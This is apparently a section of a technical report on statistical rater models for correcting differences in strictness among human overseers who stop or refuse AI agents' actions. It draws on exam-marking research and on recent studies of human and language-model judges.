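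With the error tables, the developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a case is bad. Suppose the strict and lenient overseers each have a d′ of 2 and one case in ten is bad. Considered separately, a stop by the strict overseer raises the chance from 10% to 18%, and a stop by the lenient overseer raises it to 71%. The developer can estimate the error tables without knowing the true categories. The procedure starts from a guess such as the majority vote, works out each judge's errors against that guess, uses the errors to improve the guess, and repeats.

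The Dawid–Skene model works badly if the overseers disagree about a matter of degree. Suppose the strict, middling and lenient overseers judge 1,000 cases without any noise, using the thresholds from the running example. All three stop 23 cases, the strict and middling overseers stop another 136, and the strict overseer alone stops another 341. The model can fit these numbers perfectly by placing the border between good and bad exactly at the middling overseer's threshold. In the resulting error tables, the middling overseer never errs, the strict overseer raises a false alarm in 41% of acceptable cases, and the lenient overseer misses 86% of bad ones. But all three saw every case equally clearly and differed only in their thresholds.

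The model suits questions with a factual answer, such as whether a script sent customer data to an outside server. It assumes that judges err independently given the true category, so it can't detect a script that misleads all the judges.

In the hierarchical rater model, the AI system's quality determines how likely its cases are to fall into each true category, and the overseers then perceive those categories imperfectly. In the signal detection version, each overseer has a level of discernment and a set of thresholds. Separating the two stages matters when many people judge the same few cases. If 30 overseers each judge the same ten cases, a Rasch model in which the system itself is the thing being judged treats their 300 judgments as separate pieces of evidence about it. The hierarchical model accounts for there being only ten cases, which limits the evidence about the system however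 well the overseers judge them. According to Uto and Ueno, the hierarchical model's drawback is that every new case adds another true category to estimate, which makes accurate estimation harder.

| Model | Estimates for a case | Estimates for an overseer | Suitable interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch | A position on the scale of seriousness | A threshold, and possibly a slope | Matters of degree, such as how risky a command is |
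| Dawid–Skene | The chance that it belongs to each category | An error rate for each category | Questions of fact that overseers can get wrong |
| Hierarchical with signal detection | Its true category, and the quality of the system behind it | Discernment and thresholds | Comparisons of systems in which several people judge each case |

Most recorded stops and refusals involve matters of degree, and usually only one person judges each case, so a Rasch model with shrinkage is the natural starting point.

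### A re-analysis of OpenAI's summaries

Adjusting for severity is worth doing only if it changes a conclusion. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tested whether it does, using ratings OpenAI had collected to compare ways of training a model to summarise news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on a seven-point scale for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The paper reports 639 summaries (elsewhere, 639 articles) and 6,312 ratings.

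The raters agreed only moderately. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values partly to the raters giving most summaries a 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

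Among the AI systems, a model called T5 had the highest average rating for its summaries. It scored above the human-written summaries but below a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and the other AI systems. One of the two had received severe ratings, including Rater 10's. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead a developer to choose a worse system.

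The new ranking is weaker evidence than it appears. They fitted a separate model for each system because a single model with the system as a facet could not be estimated. Each fit has its own zero point, as the table of eight cases did, so the fits share a scale only if something links them, such as holding each rater's severity constant across systems. Here the raters' estimated severities varied from system to system. A system that only severe raters had judged could then look average, because its zero point would be the average of those raters. Part of the change in ranking also appeared in a simpler model with no rater terms, so that part can't have come from adjusting for severity.

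The scale had only four items, which is short for this kind of model, and many summaries had ratings from just one person. The paper describes its results as a proof of concept and recommends a larger analysis. It shows how a developer could apply a rater model to AI evaluations, but it does not show that OpenAI's original ranking was wrong.

### Language models as raters

Language models increasingly act as judges, and it is cheap to have many of them judge the same cases, which makes their severities easier to estimate than people's. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models give 977 Portuguese school essays marks out of 1,000. The models' average marks differed by up to 219 points. Yet their correlations with human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not notice the difference in severity. Replacing one version of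 a judge with its successor shifted the marks by as much as 133 points. In a rater model, a new version should therefore count as a new overseer with its own threshold.

Sunkavalli also ranked the judges by their agreement with humans, before and after adjusting for severity. Some judges changed rank, but each change was small enough to be due to chance.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), the study most like oversight, asked nine language models to rate how hateful social media comments were and placed the models on a scale built from human ratings. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. (The paper uses "severity" for slowness to flag, the opposite of its meaning here.) Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones were slower to flag. The models also showed differential severity, in that they were readier to flag comments about Muslims than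 a constant threshold would predict, and mostly less ready to flag comments about gay people. Reversing the question order made four of the nine significantly slower to flag.

*OSReward* (2026) compares model judges' verdicts on AI agents that operate a computer with the known outcomes. Most of the judges are lenient and accept nearly everything, including failures. A smaller, strict group catches more failures but also rejects more successes. Two thirds of all the judges' errors consist of accepting an unfinished task. If a company replaced strict human reviewers with typical model judges, its agents' apparent success rate would probably rise.

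*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) favoured three of ten AI models for marking essays, but newer models have since replaced them. The method still applies, because severities have to be estimated afresh for each generation of models.

Adjusting for severity doesn't make model judges interchangeable with people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to eight human raters and 17 language models who judged the same 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. The correlation between humans and language models was only 0.15 for how far individual ratings still were from the Rasch models' predictions, a measure of where judges remain erratic after the adjustment. The language models were particularly weak at checking whether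 a summary was consistent with its source.

### Taking the threshold out of a reward model

In training, a developer wants to score behaviour that no overseer has seen. The Rasch model gives each case its own number sₙ, which is no help with a new case. The developer can replace that number with a function g(x), usually a neural network, that predicts seriousness from a description x of the case:

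P(overseer j intervenes) = logistic(g(x) − cⱼ).

Training fits g and all the thresholds together. The developer then discards the thresholds and uses g, for example by rewarding the system for behaviour with a low g.

During training, the thresholds determine how much each decision changes g. Suppose g currently puts a case at 1. The model predicts a 27% chance that the lenient overseer will stop it, so if that overseer does, the error is 0.73 and training pushes g up in proportion. The predicted chance for the strict overseer is 73%, so a stop from that overseer pushes g up by only 0.27. If an overseer lets the case pass, training pushes g down instead, by 0.73 for the strict overseer and 0.27 for the lenient one. Without the thresholds, a stop would push g up by the same amount whichever overseer made it.

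As with comparisons, the developer still has to choose the threshold above which an agent needs permission. With a rater model, the developer at least chooses it explicitly, whereas in unadjusted data the threshold depends on which overseer was on duty.

Several recent methods use annotator-specific terms in this way. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which builds a mental health dataset from clinicians' judgments, fits an offset and a slope for each clinician and leaves both out of the final calculation. *PEBS* adds a personal line to a reward model already trained on pooled data. A line that slopes upwards, as it did for all but one of the 1,394 people, can't change which of two responses scores higher for that person. Accuracy on comparisons was 68.3% both with the shrunken personal lines and with one shared slope. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the thresholds between rating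 levels together with the reward, but uses one set for all annotators.

In a comparison of two responses by the same person, a constant offset cancels out. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, therefore model a bias that doesn't cancel, namely each annotator's liking for some attribute of a response, such as its length. If r is the quality of a response and δ is 1 when the response has the attribute and 0 when it doesn't, then annotator k prefers response a to response b with probability

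logistic([r(a) + θₖδ(a)] − [r(b) + θₖδ(b)]).

The method trains the language model on r, without the bias terms θₖ. In a test, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to the responses and simulated annotators who favoured certain kinds of name. After standard training, a model that had initially used the names equally often used the favoured kind 96% of the time. The method removed 81–95% of this shift. With 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the growth in response length that standard training causes.

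Ferrara and colleagues also prove that if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but not how biased they are on average. Raising everyone's bias and lowering the attribute's true value by the same amount would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Likewise, intervention data can show that one overseer's threshold is stricter than another's, but not that all of them are too strict.

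They also found that if each of m annotators has a separate bias term, ordinary training moves the average bias m times more slowly than if the model has one shared average plus individual deviations. A developer who adds a separate threshold for each of 200 overseers, with no shared average, might therefore stop training before the thresholds have had much effect.

All of these tests used ratings or comparisons, not stops, takeovers or refusals. The methods designed for interventions, such as those of Korkmaz and Bıyık and of Teegavarapu and colleagues, use one threshold for everyone. Adding personal thresholds would be technically simple, but the benefit is still a conjecture.

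### When the estimates go wrong

Rater models treat severity as a constant to subtract. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah object that people's miscalibration need not be so simple. One person may squeeze all their ratings together at the top of the scale, while another uses only the extremes. Subtracting a constant also fails to correct severity that varies with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli found mixed evidence of such variation among model judges. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher towards better essays, on one set they showed no such pattern, and on one it was reversed.

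The objection is weaker for yes-or-no interventions. An overseer may stretch or compress the scale of seriousness, but as long as worse cases still look worse to them, they step in at a single point, and the distortion only moves that threshold. The objection applies fully to graded responses and to overseers whose threshold depends on the kind of case. For those overseers, the model needs separate thresholds for deletions, outside requests and so on, which multiplies the data needed.

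Another doubt is whether these models work at all on data from AI evaluations. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes Rasch's. AI benchmarks have few models and a great many questions, the reverse of a school exam. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical fitting methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Intervention data similarly have few overseers and very many cases. Most of an agent's cases may also be harmless and a few disastrous, so their severity would be far from a bell curve.

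This is a reason to check the estimates rather than go back to raw counts, since using them means assuming that all overseers have the same threshold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) describes a check that Jiang and colleagues recommend. The developer simulates new interventions from the fitted thresholds and seriousness values, with the same overseers on the same cases, and fits the model again. If the second fit doesn't recover the thresholds used in the simulation, the first fit shouldn't be trusted either.

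In such tests, thresholds are usually estimated more accurately than slopes. When Uto and Ueno simulated five raters who each marked three essays by 30 people, the typical error was 0.09 for severity and 0.39 for consistency. But every simulated rater marked every essay on a five-point scale, which provides far more information than a developer gets from overseers who mostly watch different cases and usually don't intervene.

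## Overlap, anchors and random assignment: the data that make severity measurable

A rater model can separate an overseer's threshold from the seriousness of the cases only if overseers reviewed some of the same cases or were assigned cases at random. Records collected from whoever was on duty often have neither overlap nor random assignment, and both are hard to add afterwards.

### Two teams with nothing in common

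In the binary rater model, the log-odds that overseer j intervenes in case n are sₙ − cⱼ. Adding any number k to every seriousness and every threshold changes nothing:

(sₙ + k) − (cⱼ + k) = sₙ − cⱼ.

Every probability is the same whatever the value of k, so no amount of data can identify k. This is harmless if all the overseers share cases, because fixing one threshold then determines all the other values.

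Now suppose the strict and middling overseers work days and both judge every daytime case. The lenient overseer works nights with a new colleague, and both judge every night-time case. Nobody judges cases from both shifts. The developer can therefore add one number to all the daytime values and a different number to all the night-time values without changing any probability.

If the daytime cases have an average seriousness of 0 and the day team has thresholds of 0 and 1, all of these explanations fit the night team's records equally well:

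| Explanation | Average night case | New colleague's threshold | Lenient overseer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases, equally strict team | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worse cases, more lenient team (the truth) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Milder cases, stricter team | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The developer can tell that the new colleague is stricter than the lenient overseer, because those two share cases. But the developer can't tell from the data whether a team is strict or got a bad batch. A model with shrinkage would still produce a threshold for everyone, because it assumes that both shifts' cases come from the same distribution. Here it would wrongly estimate that the teams are equally strict.

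Collecting several judgments of every case doesn't solve this. The two shifts in the example each have two judgments per case and still can't be compared. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that AI evaluators also need overlap between groups of raters.

### Shared cases and chains

If two overseers judge the same case, its seriousness cancels out of the comparison. For the strict and middling overseers, the model implies that

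chance that only the strict one stops it / chance that only the middling one stops it = e^(middling threshold − strict threshold).

Suppose the strict overseer and the middling overseer both judge the same 1,000 recordings. The strict overseer stops 60 that the middling one allows, and the middling overseer stops 22 that the strict one allows. The estimated difference between their thresholds is ln(60/22), or 1.0, with a standard error of √(1/60 + 1/22), or 0.25. The 918 recordings on which they agree don't affect this estimate. Shared cases must therefore include some on which overseers disagree. The developer would learn almost nothing about severity from a thousand recordings of an agent renaming files.

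Overseers can also be linked indirectly. McManus and colleagues describe examiners A, B, C and D at one centre and E, F, G and H at another. If A marks with B, B with C and C with D, their severities can be put on one scale, but they can't be compared with those of the other four. If E later travels to the first centre and marks with A, all eight are linked. The comparison between centres depends entirely on how many candidates A and E mark together and on whether E is equally strict at both centres.

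*There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a longer chain. Each of 99 people rated four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. This design needs little work from each person, but errors accumulate along the chain. If a comparison between neighbours has a standard error of e, a comparison between people on opposite sides of the ring has one of about √(49 × 50 / 99) × e, or 5e.

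### Anchor cases

The alternative to a chain is to give everyone the same anchor cases. *Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course* shows that a few can be enough. Three university instructors had each marked their own students' exam essays, 109 in total. The researchers picked two essays from each class at random and had all three instructors mark those six. This put the instructors on one scale and showed that they differed in severity.

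DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) compared ways of arranging the overlap between raters in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*. When two raters scored every examinee, it made little difference whether a rater shared many examinees with two colleagues or one examinee with each of many colleagues. When most examinees had only one rating, as most actions by AI agents do, the standard errors were smallest if all raters scored a common set of examinees.

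The sparser the rest of the data, the more anchors are needed. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated pairs of exams that shared some raters and tasks, with weaker candidates in the second exam. With 100 candidates and every rater marking everything, one shared rater and two shared tasks were enough. When 80% of the possible marks were missing, at least six shared raters and tasks were needed in total, and with 1,000 candidates and 90% missing, at least twelve. If 20 overseers each judge different cases, 95% of the possible judgments are missing.

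In the simulations in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018), a smaller linking set hardly affected estimates for examinees and tasks, but it affected estimates for raters more. A link strong enough to compare agents may therefore be too weak to justify telling a particular overseer that they are lenient.

Anchors can also link different periods. Winsteps' program Facets lets the user fix some values while it estimates the rest. A developer could estimate the seriousness of 50 recordings in spring, then show them again in autumn with their spring values fixed. If the middling overseer stops as many of the recordings as before but fewer of the agent's new actions, the agent has probably improved or received easier work. If the overseer also stops fewer of the recordings, the overseer has become laxer.

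This assumes that the recordings still mean the same thing to the overseer. However, the overseer may remember them, or may have learned since spring that the deleted files had backups. When Uto let about half of the shared raters and tasks change slightly between exams, linking the exams accurately required one or two more of them.

### Random assignment

If a developer assigns cases at random, each overseer gets the same mix of cases on average, so the developer can compare intervention rates directly even if no two overseers share a case. The mixes will still differ somewhat by chance. If two overseers each get 100 random cases whose seriousness has a standard deviation of 1, the average seriousness of their cases will typically differ by about 0.14.

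Assignment that only looks random can distort estimates of severity. McManus and colleagues treat the allocation of examiners to candidates in PACES as random to a first approximation, but they mention an exception. The most experienced UK examiners travel to centres outside the UK, where candidates often have a lower pass rate, so these examiners' raw marks would make them look harsher than they are.

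If assignment wasn't random, an analyst can still assume that each group's cases were equally good on average and set the group averages equal. Psychometricians call this group anchoring. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested it in simulations and on 13 raters' scores for 75 high-school musicians. Estimates of the students' achievement were generally about as close to the complete-data results under group anchoring as under partly linked designs, but the estimates of rater severity were less stable. To use group anchoring for the day and night teams, an analyst would have to assume that night work is no riskier.

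### Examiners who never meet the same candidates

Medical schools have the day-and-night problem on a large scale. In a common type of practical exam, students move between stations and perform a clinical task at each. Large schools run several copies of the exam in parallel, each with its own examiners and students. In *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021) used video to link these groups.

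The 2019 exam at Keele University had 113 students, 12 stations and eight groups of examiners. The researchers filmed six students and asked examiners to score four recordings from their own station, in addition to their live marking. Of the 96 examiners, 73 took part, and the video scores made up 17.7% of the data. The researchers then used the video scores in a many-facet Rasch model to put all eight groups on one scale.

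The strictest group would have given an average student 18.6 points out of 27, and the most lenient 20.5. That gap is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the students' ability. Adjusting for it changed the scores of 40% of students by at least half a standard deviation. Yeates and colleagues also tried every pass mark from 16 to 19 in steps of 0.1. Depending on the mark, the adjustment changed whether between one student (0.9%) and 18 students (15.9%) passed or failed, with a median of six.

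Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 126 students at two hospitals 37 miles apart in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*. The examiner groups differed by up to 6.9% of the maximum score, but the two hospitals differed by only 1.3%. One examiner group looked the strictest on raw averages but was the second most lenient after adjustment. Adjustment changed only one student's result, from pass to fail, because almost everyone was well above the pass mark. But it moved 27% of students up or down the class ranking by at least a tenth of its length.

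Examiners in this second exam scored fewer than half of the recordings they were offered. They scored only 31% at the hospital where the groups seemed to differ most, so some of those differences may be estimation errors.

Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, tested how much the adjustments depend on the recordings. They deleted some of the video scores from the 2019 exam and refitted the model. With three recordings per examiner instead of four, the new adjustments had a median correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. With two it was 0.85, and with one it was 0.52. Adjustments based on two recordings had a median correlation of only 0.58 with adjustments based on the other two, so a student's adjusted score could depend considerably on which classmates the researchers had filmed.

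### Stepping in changes what happens next

An overseer who steps in changes what happens next, so two overseers who start with the same task soon face different cases, as happened to the web users in Guo and colleagues' study. Two examiners, by contrast, can watch the same candidate to the end because neither changes the performance.

Suppose an agent first takes a doubtful action, with a seriousness of 1, and then, if nobody stops it, a worse one, with a seriousness of 3. A stop ends the run. Each run is randomly assigned to either the strict overseer, whose threshold is 0 in log-odds units, or the lenient one, whose threshold is 2.

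| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the first action | 73% | 27% |
| Sees the second action | 27% | 73% |
| Stops the second action, having seen it | 95% | 73% |
| Share of runs stopped | 99% | 80% |
| Share of actions seen that are stopped | 78% | 46% |

The true difference between the two overseers' thresholds is 2. Converting the shares of runs stopped into log-odds would give 2.9, and using the shares of actions would give 1.4. Random assignment gave both overseers the same first action, but the lenient overseer let through more of the serious actions that followed. Comparing only the first actions gives the right answer. So does a rater model that is given each action's severity, since it can then relate each decision to the severity of the action involved.

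### Designs for systems that overseers can interrupt

A developer can show many overseers recordings of the same runs and ask when they would have stepped in. The recordings should come from runs that nobody interrupted, preferably in a simulation where the agent can do no harm. But a viewer has nothing to lose and no other work to do, and so may judge differently from someone in charge of a live system.

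The exam studies offer some reassurance about this. When examiners scored the same performance live and on video, the video scores were neither systematically higher nor lower. In the 2019 exam, the average difference was 0.16 points out of 27. But in the exam at two hospitals, an examiner's two scores for one performance could differ by about six points in either direction. These examiners had also seen the students live first, and remembering the first score may have brought the second closer to it. Most importantly, they were giving marks and weren't expected to stop a student mid-procedure. An overseer who has to decide within seconds whether to grab the wheel might behave quite differently when watching a recording.

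Yeates and colleagues also used the 2019 exam to compare two ways of collecting such judgments. Of the examiners asked to score recordings in gaps during the exam, 90% took part, compared with 63% of those who could score them online over the next three weeks. Scoring during the exam made each session 40 minutes longer. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores, but the uncertainty ranged up to 1.5 points, not much smaller than the gap between the strictest and most lenient groups. Examiners who waited longer did not score less accurately.

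A second person can also watch the live run and press a button that records when they would have intervened, without affecting the run. This resembles the paired marking in PACES, and both people see the same system under the same conditions. However, it doubles the labour, and the second person knows that someone else is responsible. The comparison also ends when the active overseer steps in. If the strict overseer is in charge, the developer will rarely find out when the lenient one would have stopped the run. Putting the lenient overseer in charge would reveal more, but it is safe only if nothing serious can go wrong.

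A developer can also plant identical cases in different people's ordinary work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. People then respond in their normal setting, without knowing which case is the test. But if a planted case is implausible or appears often, they may notice it and become more careful than usual. Planting many bad cases also makes them more common, which may itself move people's thresholds. The developer also has to make sure a planted action can't run if someone approves it.

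Finally, the developer can assign overseers to runs at random. This requires no extra judgments and uses real work, but it needs a shared pool of overseers, and the users of a personal coding agent aren't one. The later parts of the runs still differ, and if interventions are rare, the developer needs many runs. Random assignment works well with recordings, which can be used to check whether differences in live intervention rates come from the overseers.

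### How many cases, and how serious

Suppose an overseer judges n cases that all have the same known seriousness and intervenes in a share p of them. The standard error of the estimated threshold, in log-odds units, is then

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

| Intervention rate | Standard error with 100 cases | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 15.9% | 0.27 | 187 |
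| 2.3% | 0.67 | about 1,100 |

An overseer who intervenes at a rate of 2.3% also has a 10% chance of never intervening in 100 cases, and the basic model then gives no finite estimate. The figures in the table are optimistic, because developers usually have to estimate the seriousness of the cases as well.

Anchors should lie near the overseers' thresholds. With 100 anchors exactly at an overseer's threshold, the standard error of the estimated threshold is 0.20. It rises to 0.23 if the anchors are 1 log-odds away, 0.47 at a distance of 3, and 0.75 at 4. If thresholds range from 0 to 2, the anchors should cover that range. A command that every attentive person would refuse can help identify overseers who aren't reading, but it can't distinguish strict overseers from lenient ones.

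The choice of anchors matters less with graded ratings, because a scale with several levels has several boundaries and most anchors will be near one of them. Wind and Jones (2018), in *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks*, found that estimates from ratings of teachers were not systematically less precise when the anchors covered a different range of scores from the ordinary ratings.

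Some anchors work better than others. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, had all the raters in a scoring session for an English speaking test rate the same six tapes. Every set of tapes she tried put all the raters on one scale, but the links were most stable with high-scoring tapes, less stable with middling ones and least stable with low-scoring ones. A developer should therefore try out possible anchors on a few overseers before relying on them.

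### When adjusting makes things worse

If thresholds in the pool of overseers have variance τ², data not adjusted for severity contain an error with that variance. Subtracting an estimate of each overseer's threshold removes this error but adds the estimate's sampling error, which has variance V. A full adjustment therefore helps only if V is smaller than τ².

The PACES examiners' severities had a standard deviation of 0.33, which gives a τ² of 0.11. If overseers differ that little, full adjustment using an estimate with a standard error of 0.2 (V = 0.04) removes more than half of the error variance. With a standard error of 0.67 (V = 0.45), full adjustment would make the error variance about four times as large. Shrinkage would then apply only a fifth of the estimated difference and do slightly better than no adjustment. If overseers' thresholds had a standard deviation of 1, applying even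 the imprecise estimate in full would be better than not adjusting.

Yeates and McCray (2024) found the same pattern in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, where they simulated the video method with known true scores. They modelled two schools in which the stricter examiners had the abler students, so that raw averages would hide the difference. The table gives results for 12 stations, four recordings per examiner and 80% of examiners taking part.

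| Difference in strictness between schools (share of the marking scale) | Change in average error after adjustment | Students whose score became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2% | 49% |
| 5% | −17% | 59% |
| 10% | −44% | 75% |
| 20% | −71% | 92% |

When the schools did not differ and only half of the examiners scored two recordings each, adjustment increased the average error by 22%, compared with 3% when no examiner scored any recordings. Even when every examiner scored eight recordings, adjustment reduced the error by only 6%, because individual marks contained so much random variation.

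Yeates and McCray recommend first using the recordings to check whether the groups of examiners differ. If the difference is 10–20% of the scale, they would consider adjusting the scores. At 5–10%, they would keep the original scores and work with the examiners. Their caution seems reasonable because adjustment reduced the error at 5% in the table but increased it by 6% with 18 stations.

Their percentages apply to exam marks and don't transfer directly to stops and refusals. A developer could run a similar simulation with their own numbers of overseers, anchors and interventions before deciding whether to adjust.

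## Which differences to remove, which to keep, and how to combine the rest

Yeates and McCray knew every simulated student's true score, so any difference in strictness was an error by definition. Nobody has true scores for an AI agent's actions. When the strict overseer stops a deletion that the lenient one would allow, one of them may be mistaken, but they may also know different things or have different things to lose. A developer therefore needs a reason to treat severity as an error. The argument for doing so runs:

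1. All overseers judge the same thing, namely how serious a case is.
2. An overseer's threshold carries no information about how serious the cases are.
3. The signal should express one common standard.
4. So the developer should remove differences in severity before pooling.

The three premises are roughly true for many exams. But any of them can fail when people oversee AI agents, and the remedy depends on which one fails.

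### Overseers who rank cases differently

A basic rater model gives each case one position on one scale. This makes sense only if overseers agree, apart from noise, about which of any two cases is worse. If some overseers think leaked data is worse than lost files and others think the opposite, there is no common order to estimate.

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, looked for this kind of disagreement among ten people who each labelled the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. All ten labelled 5.2% of the comments racist and 23.8% not racist. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389. The model gives each annotator a threshold and a slope, and sorts the annotators into groups, each with its own scale of how racist the comments are. It estimates the number of groups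 from the data and could have found only one.

The model sorted people into two groups, of six and four, whose scales had a correlation of 0.60. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two groups would put a random pair of comments in the same order about 70% of the time. They disagreed most about comments that mixed political opinion with possible hostility.

People within each group differed in strictness. In the notation used here, thresholds ran from −0.05 to 1.38 in the larger group and from −0.08 to 1.10 in the smaller one. Individuals called between 379 and 1,575 comments racist, but sorting them by this count would have mixed the two groups together. Strictness was separate from perspective, so a developer could remove differences in strictness without losing those in perspective.

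This conclusion rests on only ten people with similar backgrounds. The published comparison of model fit also tests whether the two scales are related, not whether two scales predict people's labels better than one. People probably disagree more about racism than about whether a command will destroy files.

A developer can test whether overseers judge cases on the same scale by fitting one model with a single scale and another with several, then comparing how well they predict decisions left out of the fitting. The group-specific models in Guo and colleagues' study can't answer this question because they predict when people step in, not which cases they consider worse. If several scales clearly predict better, the developer should adjust for overseers' strictness within each group and keep the scales separate, because averaging them could rank cases in an order that no group accepts.

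### A strict overseer may know more

Suppose the strict overseer has had to restore lost files and knows that the nightly backup often fails. The overseer therefore stops deletions that look harmless to everyone else. If most of the agent's work involves deleting files, a rater model will attribute the extra stops to a low threshold and subtract them, which also discards what the overseer knows about the backup.

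An overseer may also be strict because they know less, as with the radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia and also missed more of it. The developer can't tell which explanation is right from the intervention records alone, so they have to look at outcomes.

To compare two overseers' thresholds, the developer needs only the cases on which they disagree. Of the 1,000 cases in the running example, the strict overseer stops 341 that the middling one allows. The developer could run these actions in an isolated copy of the system and count how many do harm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, stopping all 341 is worthwhile when more than one in ten, or more than 34, would be harmful. The strict overseer's threshold is therefore better than the middling one's if 60 are harmful, but worse if only five are.

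The harmful cases may also share a feature, such as a particular server. If so, the developer should add that fact to the description of each case, so that other overseers and the reward model can use it. This is better than giving the strict overseer extra weight everywhere, including on subjects they know nothing about.

When nobody can run the action safely, experts can review it instead. But experts have their own thresholds, which will partly shape their answers if they are asked "should someone have stopped this?" It is safer to ask them what the action would have done, without telling them who stopped it.

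*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) considers giving more weight to experienced evaluators, although democratic voting rules normally treat all voters alike. It also discusses whether "correcting" people's feedback might remove valuable information or let someone deliberately discard inconvenient feedback. A developer can guard against these risks by keeping the original interventions and publishing results with and without the adjustment.

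### Scoring habits

The second premise is most plausible for differences in how people use the available answers. Two people may think an action is equally bad, yet one rates it 2 out of 4 and the other rates it 3.

In *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such habits from responsiveness, their term for how well a person's scores follow the seriousness of a harm. They used ratings from people in 30 demographic groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender, who scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five experts also judged each image safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and on average about four of the five agreed.

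The other raters could disagree widely. The 35 scores for one image a model produced from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory" covered the whole scale. Six people gave it a 4, and one gave it a 0.

Mishra and colleagues calculated two measures for each group. The first shows whether the experts are more likely to call an image unsafe with each step up the scale. The second shows whether the scores separate the images the experts consider unsafe from those they consider safe.

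| | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores go with more expert objections | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Scores separate unsafe images from safe ones | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Most groups could thus distinguish clearly unsafe images from safe ones about equally well, but they differed in how much more a 3 meant than a 2. Raters as a whole also responded most strongly to sexual content (0.55 on the combined measure), followed by violence (0.38) and bias (0.30).

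The two measures don't fully separate habits from perception. In a simulation, Mishra and colleagues made raters systematically lower some scores. The first measure hardly changed, but the second fell considerably, so the second partly reflects leniency. The group results also rest on few people per image. For the stubbed toe, 25 of the 30 groups had a single rater.

A more basic difficulty is that the experts' guidelines define what counts as unsafe, so a group that sees a real harm the guidelines omit will look unresponsive. Mishra and colleagues propose prioritising images that highly responsive groups consider very unsafe, but this could favour groups that already agree with the experts. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes one true level of seriousness for each image, and suggest using other raters' judgments as the reference in future work.

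A yes-or-no question creates another kind of habit, because sometimes a person thinks either answer would be reasonable but has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Suppose 30% of people say an overseer should stop an action. Perhaps those 30% think stopping is the only reasonable response and everyone else thinks it wrong. Or perhaps 60% think either response is reasonable, and half of them happened to choose "stop". The answers are the same in both situations, so no amount of yes-or-no data can distinguish them.

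Developers usually pick the AI judge whose answers best match people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues compared this method with one that asks raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the judges picked by the usual method were up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets at filtering content or estimating how common some property was.

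An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), illustrates how much these habits vary. When AI judges said that a summary wasn't fluent, the estimated chance that they would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. Because the datasets contained only people's forced choices, the researchers had to assume various human response sets, so the 31% describes plausible scenarios, not the measured habits of real people. They also assumed that all human raters choose between reasonable answers in the same way, but a strict overseer and a lenient one may choose differently.

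The idea is still useful for deciding what to remove. The strict and lenient overseers disagree about 477 of the 1,000 cases. A developer could show them these cases again and ask each whether stopping, not stopping, or either would be reasonable. If both answer "either" for 300 of them, the developer can remove those disagreements without overruling anyone. In the other 177, at least one overseer thinks the other's response would be wrong, and no statistical adjustment can settle whether it would be.

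Asking about every case would be slow, but in the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to correct the rest almost as well as complete data did. If overseers differ in their habits, a developer would need such a sample from each one.

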